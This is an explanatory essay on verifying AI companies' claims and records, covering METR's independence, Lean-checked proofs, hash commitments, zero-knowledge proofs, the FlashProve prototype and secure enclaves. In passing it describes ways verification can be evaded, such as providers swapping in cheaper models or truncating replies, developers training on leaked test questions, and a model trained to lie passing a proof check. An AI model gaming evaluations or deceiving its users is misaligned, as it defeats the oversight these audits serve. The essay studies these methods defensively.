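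METR relies on donations and doesn't accept them from employees of the leading AI companies. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing in its reports any conflict it can't remove. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, so its survival depends less on the tokens.

An evaluator can't test a model without using it, so free tokens for testing are part of the access. METR says it also uses free tokens from AI companies for its own research and engineering. Those are much more like a payment, and METR could now afford to buy them.

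METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its finances are. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate. In November it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's wording, and said that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The finding that progress had doubled is weaker evidence, because Amodei had already been warning that AI was speeding up AI research, and an evaluator who wanted to please him could have said the same.

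Gyges is also right that METR is small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. That was enough to study one question in depth, but a team of that size couldn't supervise everything Anthropic does.

### Why bank examiners are different

The comparison with banking is the weakest part of Amodei's case. Bank examiners work for government agencies that can fine a bank or order it to change, and the bank can't send them away if it dislikes their findings. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could end the arrangement. Gyges thinks the company could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

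Bank examiners can publish less than METR can, since their reports on American banks are generally confidential. Confidentiality can work for them because their agency can act on a report that the public never reads. METR has no such powers, and its main influence comes from what it publishes. Each redaction therefore weakens METR more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

Gyges also proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR should do this because it would cost little compared with its new funding and would not require Anthropic to reveal anything.

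### What counts as an audit

A company could describe almost any of these arrangements as an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" meant to make such claims comparable. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, which requires continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

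METR's eleven-week assessment seems closer to the lower end of this scale. METR had unusually extensive access for an outsider, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's data and interviews with the company's staff. The embedded team may be able to do more if it stays for years and can choose which records to examine.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge on outside checks, which Anthropic describes as a promise to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may have to start work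 without them.

Anthropic's summary of the pledge doesn't specify what an auditor may see, who pays, or whether the company can block publication. Under that wording, a company could comply by giving METR's team a desk and access to its internal data, or by showing a consultant a single report and keeping the right to block publication of the review.

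## Can work be verified without showing how it was done?

An auditor can verify some work without seeing how anyone did it. A computer can check a mathematical proof no matter who or what found it, and cryptography can show that a log hasn't changed or that a particular model wrote an answer. These methods would have settled few of the disputes over AI records so far, because the people in those disputes mostly wanted to know whether a search was fair or a record was complete.

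### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and show that their sum is 2(a + b). The kernel can check those steps without the author's notes or failed attempts.

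On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI published almost none of the record of how the model produced the manuscripts. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that only the ten results with summaries came with prompts.

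This secrecy does little harm when Lean has fully checked a theorem. Mathematicians may want to learn from the reasoning, but they don't need it to accept the result. Papers that Lean hasn't fully checked need human readers. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

The kernel checks a proof of whatever statement the code contains, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. The two can differ subtly. Lean's natural numbers start at zero and subtraction on them stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. A statement can also include a condition that nothing meets. A theorem about every number that is both even and odd is true whatever it asserts, because no such number exists.

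Some of OpenAI's files have a more obvious gap. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes Xena's estimate that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but a reader told that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

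Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena wrote that AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's files.

Lean itself can also have bugs. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, according to the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such a bug is less worrying than a mismatched statement, because anyone can rerun a published proof on the corrected version or on a separately written checker, while spotting a mismatch usually takes a person who understands the mathematics.

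Lean also can't confirm the success rate OpenAI reports for its model. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and got solutions or progress on 372, or about 9 per cent. If the model had tried 40,000 problems to get the same results, each proof would be just as valid, but the model would be much less impressive. An auditor checking the 9 per cent would need a record of the failures, as Anthropic did in the Concord case.

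Few professions can use this method. Nobody knows how to state in Lean that a legal memo gives good advice, for example. Programmers can prove that a program meets a specification, but the specification itself may be wrong.

### Committing to a record

An auditor who does need the process record will want to know that nobody has rewritten it. The record's holder can let the auditor check this by creating a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the record, and either publishing the commitment in advance or giving it to somebody independent. A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and finding a second text with the same string is practically impossible.

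A plain hash doesn't hide a short entry well. An opponent who suspects that a lawyer typed "What is our weakest argument?" can hash that question and see whether the result is on the list. The holder can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until revealing the entry.

Suppose a company has a log of 1,000 prompts and answers, and gives an independent party their fingerprints on the day the work ends. A year later, an auditor picks 60 entries at random. The company hands over the text and the random number for each one, and she recalculates their fingerprints. The other 940 entries stay private.

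Suppose also that the company rewrote 50 entries after committing to them and destroyed the originals. Each entry she opens reveals any change, so she misses the tampering only if all 60 come from the 950 entries the company left alone:

Chance of missing it = 950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941 ≈ 4%

She therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one altered entry. If the company altered only one, her chance is 60 in 1,000, or 6 per cent.

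| Entries altered | Chance that 60 random openings catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 50 | 96% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

She would have to open 950 of the entries to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single altered one, which would leave very little private. Random opening works well for detecting widespread tampering, but like elusion sampling, it can easily miss one crucial document.

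The privacy risk can be calculated the same way. If ten entries mention a patient, the auditor has a 46 per cent chance of opening at least one. The company can't be allowed to withhold those entries, because it could then withhold the altered ones too. A judge or special master could open the sample instead, which would keep the patient's details from the other side.

The auditor should choose the entries only after the company has committed to them, and in a way it can't predict. She should also count an entry the company can't produce as a failure. Otherwise the company could claim to have lost the 50 entries it rewrote.

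### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so the checker doesn't have to open any entries. In a well-known illustration, a red ball and a green ball look identical to a colour-blind checker, but her friend says they are different colours.

She holds one ball in each hand, puts her hands behind her back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. Then she shows them again and asks her friend whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always tell. If the balls are identical, he has to guess, and he will be right half the time. The chance that he guesses correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

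The game has the three properties that cryptographers require of a zero-knowledge proof. It is complete because a truthful friend will pass. It is sound because a lying friend will almost certainly fail, with each extra round halving his chance of passing. It is zero-knowledge because the friend's answers tell the checker only whether she swapped the balls, which she already knew. She learns that the balls differ, but not which one is red.

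The friend must not be able to predict the swaps. Most practical systems replace the live checker with challenges computed from a hash of the prover's own earlier messages. The prover can't control the hash's output. This produces a single file that anyone can check later.

A company could in principle use this method to prove anything a computer can test against a committed record. It could prove, for example, that a log contains exactly 312 prompts, or that none of them mentions a certain name. Northpointe could have proved that one fixed formula produced Eric Loomis's risk scores and everyone else's, without revealing the formula. Loomis would then have known that nobody had changed the formula for him, but not whether it gave too much weight to arrests.

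### FlashProve

Someone who pays for an AI model can't normally tell which model answered. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dishonest provider can replace an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that an attacker could also tamper with the reply, and introduces FlashProve, a prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs to detect both problems.

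The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each request, it then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave that reply to that input. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve, a prototype of this method, on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Meta already publishes that model's weights, so the test put no secrets at risk. The table gives the costs reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

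| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Storing or sending a proof | About 19 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, with no AI chip |

Making a proof with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, but this is still a large improvement. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same amount when it works in large batches.

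Few companies would accept this overhead for every reply, but an auditor may not need them to. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so she could choose replies at random and ask the provider to prove only those. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of its replies, 60 proofs would expose it about 95 per cent of the time, however many replies it had sent. The provider would have to keep all the prompts and replies until she had chosen which ones to check.

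FlashProve could also stop the cheating that Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated, in which a developer secretly returns the model's response to a different input. Unlike their detectors, a proof that ties the response to the input would catch the substitution almost every time. The proof would not detect a model that its developer had trained to lie, because the right weights would still have produced the response.

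### What FlashProve leaves out

The prototype isn't ready for commercial use, and Anthropic describes it as "intermediate progress". Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens and covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Many of the chains of thought in Young's tests were longer than 1,024 tokens, and commercial chatbots usually add some randomness when picking tokens.

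FlashProve also runs the model with whole-number arithmetic, which slightly changes the results. *Sable* (2026), the paper on a rival system, reports that FlashProve's top-ranked next token differed from that of the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. *Sable* also says that FlashProve's developers didn't test how well the whole-number version performs tasks, so it is unclear whether its answers are worse. Over a long reply, the two versions would often use different words, so a proof about the whole-number version isn't evidence about the 16-bit version.

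*Sable* (2026) identifies a more serious gap in FlashProve, which will verify a reply that the provider has cut short as if it were complete. A provider could delete a final paragraph beginning "However, this drug may be dangerous if" and still supply a valid proof. Sable's own proofs cover the whole reply, including the rule for when the model stops and any random choices it makes. But they are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's. They also aren't zero-knowledge yet, so Sable isn't suitable for a company that has to keep its weights secret.

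Hidden reasoning would also be a problem for the FlashProve check, which uses the input and the reply. A reasoning model's answer also depends on text that the user never sees, so the provider would have to reveal the model's chain of thought or extend the proof to cover text that stays hidden. Confidential instructions that a company adds to every prompt create the same problem.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services. The design needs about 32 bytes of stored data per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size, and one version needs twice that. A large AI company could easily afford this, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

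FlashProve is also AI-assisted work. Claude helped build it, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to compare them by hand, as mathematicians must do with OpenAI's formal statements and papers.

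The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantees. A bug in it can't make a correct checker accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights, so the provider has more reason than the user to worry about such bugs.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has the model's weights can check an answer without a cryptographic proof by running the model on the same input on her own computer and comparing the results. But computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. These small differences can change the next word the model produces, which can make an honest provider look dishonest.

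*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that these rounding decisions are predictable, so a checker can reproduce them exactly by simulating the provider's chip in software. The provider doesn't have to produce proofs, but it has to let its weights run on the checker's machines. This may suit an inspector working under a treaty between governments, but most companies wouldn't give an outside researcher that access.

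### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It lets two sides run a computation together without showing each other their data. The chip also issues a signed certificate stating which code is running, so people elsewhere can check it. According to the page for *AViD Workshop 2026*, many modern processors and some AI chips already have this feature.

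OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how it worked:

1. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied test code and a private set of biology questions and answers.
2. Both sides approved the code.
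3. The enclave held the model and the questions while the code ran.
4. It produced certificates showing that it had run only the approved code.

The test took less than two hours once everything was in place. Anthropic didn't see the questions, some of which might have been useful to someone making a biological weapon, and the institute didn't get the weights.

An enclave needs much less computing power than a zero-knowledge proof because it only has to run the computation. But both sides have to trust the company that made the chip, since a design flaw or a stolen signing key could make a false certificate look real. Security researchers have broken several commercial enclaves, in some cases by tampering with the hardware. Anthropic and the institute also had to read the test code carefully, because a certificate that the approved code had run would be accurate even if that code copied a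 question into a report for Anthropic.

An enclave could also avoid the trade-off in the example of the 1,000 log entries. A program inside the enclave could compare every entry with its fingerprint and report only the number that didn't match. The auditor would catch even a single alteration without anyone reading about the patient.

### The auditor's secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both companies and their evaluators need privacy, and that the usual methods protect evaluators' privacy poorly. They call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy". Most discussions of audits consider only the company's need for privacy.

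Test questions are the clearest example, because a company that sees them can train its model on the answers. The model will then do well even if it lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. An evaluator who sends her questions through the company's ordinary service has already disclosed them to the company, as the plaintiffs' lawyers in Tremblay did with their prompts.

A contract can forbid a company to look at the evaluator's questions or train on them, but the evaluator would struggle to tell whether the company had complied. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider cryptography and secure hardware. FlashProve protects only the company, because the company has to read the questions to answer them. The enclave trial protected both sides, so it is better evidence that mutual privacy is achievable, but one short test doesn't show that an enclave would work for a long investigation.

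Mutual privacy also makes some cheating harder. If the developer can't see the questions, it has to prepare the model for anything the evaluator might ask, which comes much closer to fixing the model's faults than training it to pass a known test would.

If the auditor keeps its test questions secret, however, the company can't object that a question is ambiguous or that the answer key is wrong. The auditor could deal with this by releasing some questions after the test and replacing them before the next one.

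### Supervised reading rooms

People sometimes have to read the record themselves, because no program can judge whether a search was fair. In a supervised reading room, they read it on a computer with no internet connection, usually at the holder's office or a law firm. They must keep their phones outside and may take only limited notes, and someone watches them or checks the notes before they leave.

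Cybergenetics offered Corey Pickett's expert an arrangement like this, but would not have let him run the code. A better arrangement would have let him run the program on his own test samples and kept the results on the machine until both sides had looked at them.

The holder has to trust the reader not to misuse what she remembers, and she has to trust that the holder has loaded the whole record. If the holder committed to the record earlier, the reader can at least check that the files in the room match the fingerprints.

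A supervisor who works for the holder can also see which files the reader opens and for how long, which in a lawsuit could reveal her side's strategy. A neutral supervisor would be better, and could check her notes for trade secrets without telling the holder what else they contained.

The four methods divide the trust differently:

| Method | Whom the holder has to trust | Whom the auditor has to trust |
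|---|---|---|
| Random opening | The auditor, with the entries she opens | Whoever kept the fingerprints |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The people who wrote the software that makes the proof | The people who designed the proof and wrote the software that checks it |
| Secure enclave | The chipmaker and whoever reviewed the code | The chipmaker and whoever reviewed the code |
| Reading room | The reader and the supervisor | The holder, to load the whole record |

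### Unchanged, but perhaps incomplete

A record can be false or incomplete before anyone commits to it. Suppose the drug company's lawyer asks her firm's chatbot some careful questions and asks the awkward ones on her own phone. If her firm commits to its log that evening, every fingerprint will match a year later, but the auditor still won't know about the questions she asked on her phone. The lawyer could also invent a set of notes at the end of the day, and the commitment would prove only that the notes existed when it was made.

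Committing earlier and more often leaves less time to invent a record. If the AI provider makes the commitment as each prompt arrives, the user can't quietly leave out a failed attempt made on that account. Numbering the entries would also make later deletions obvious. CLF could have used such a log to show that nobody had rewritten the Oreskes team's prompts after Shell asked for them. Shell could still have asked whether Alexander Kaurov had tried other prompts on another account.

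Proof that a given model wrote an answer also does not show that the answer is right. The expert who asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was not at fault might one day be able to prove which model replied and that nobody altered the reply, but jurors still would not know from this whether 3M was at fault.
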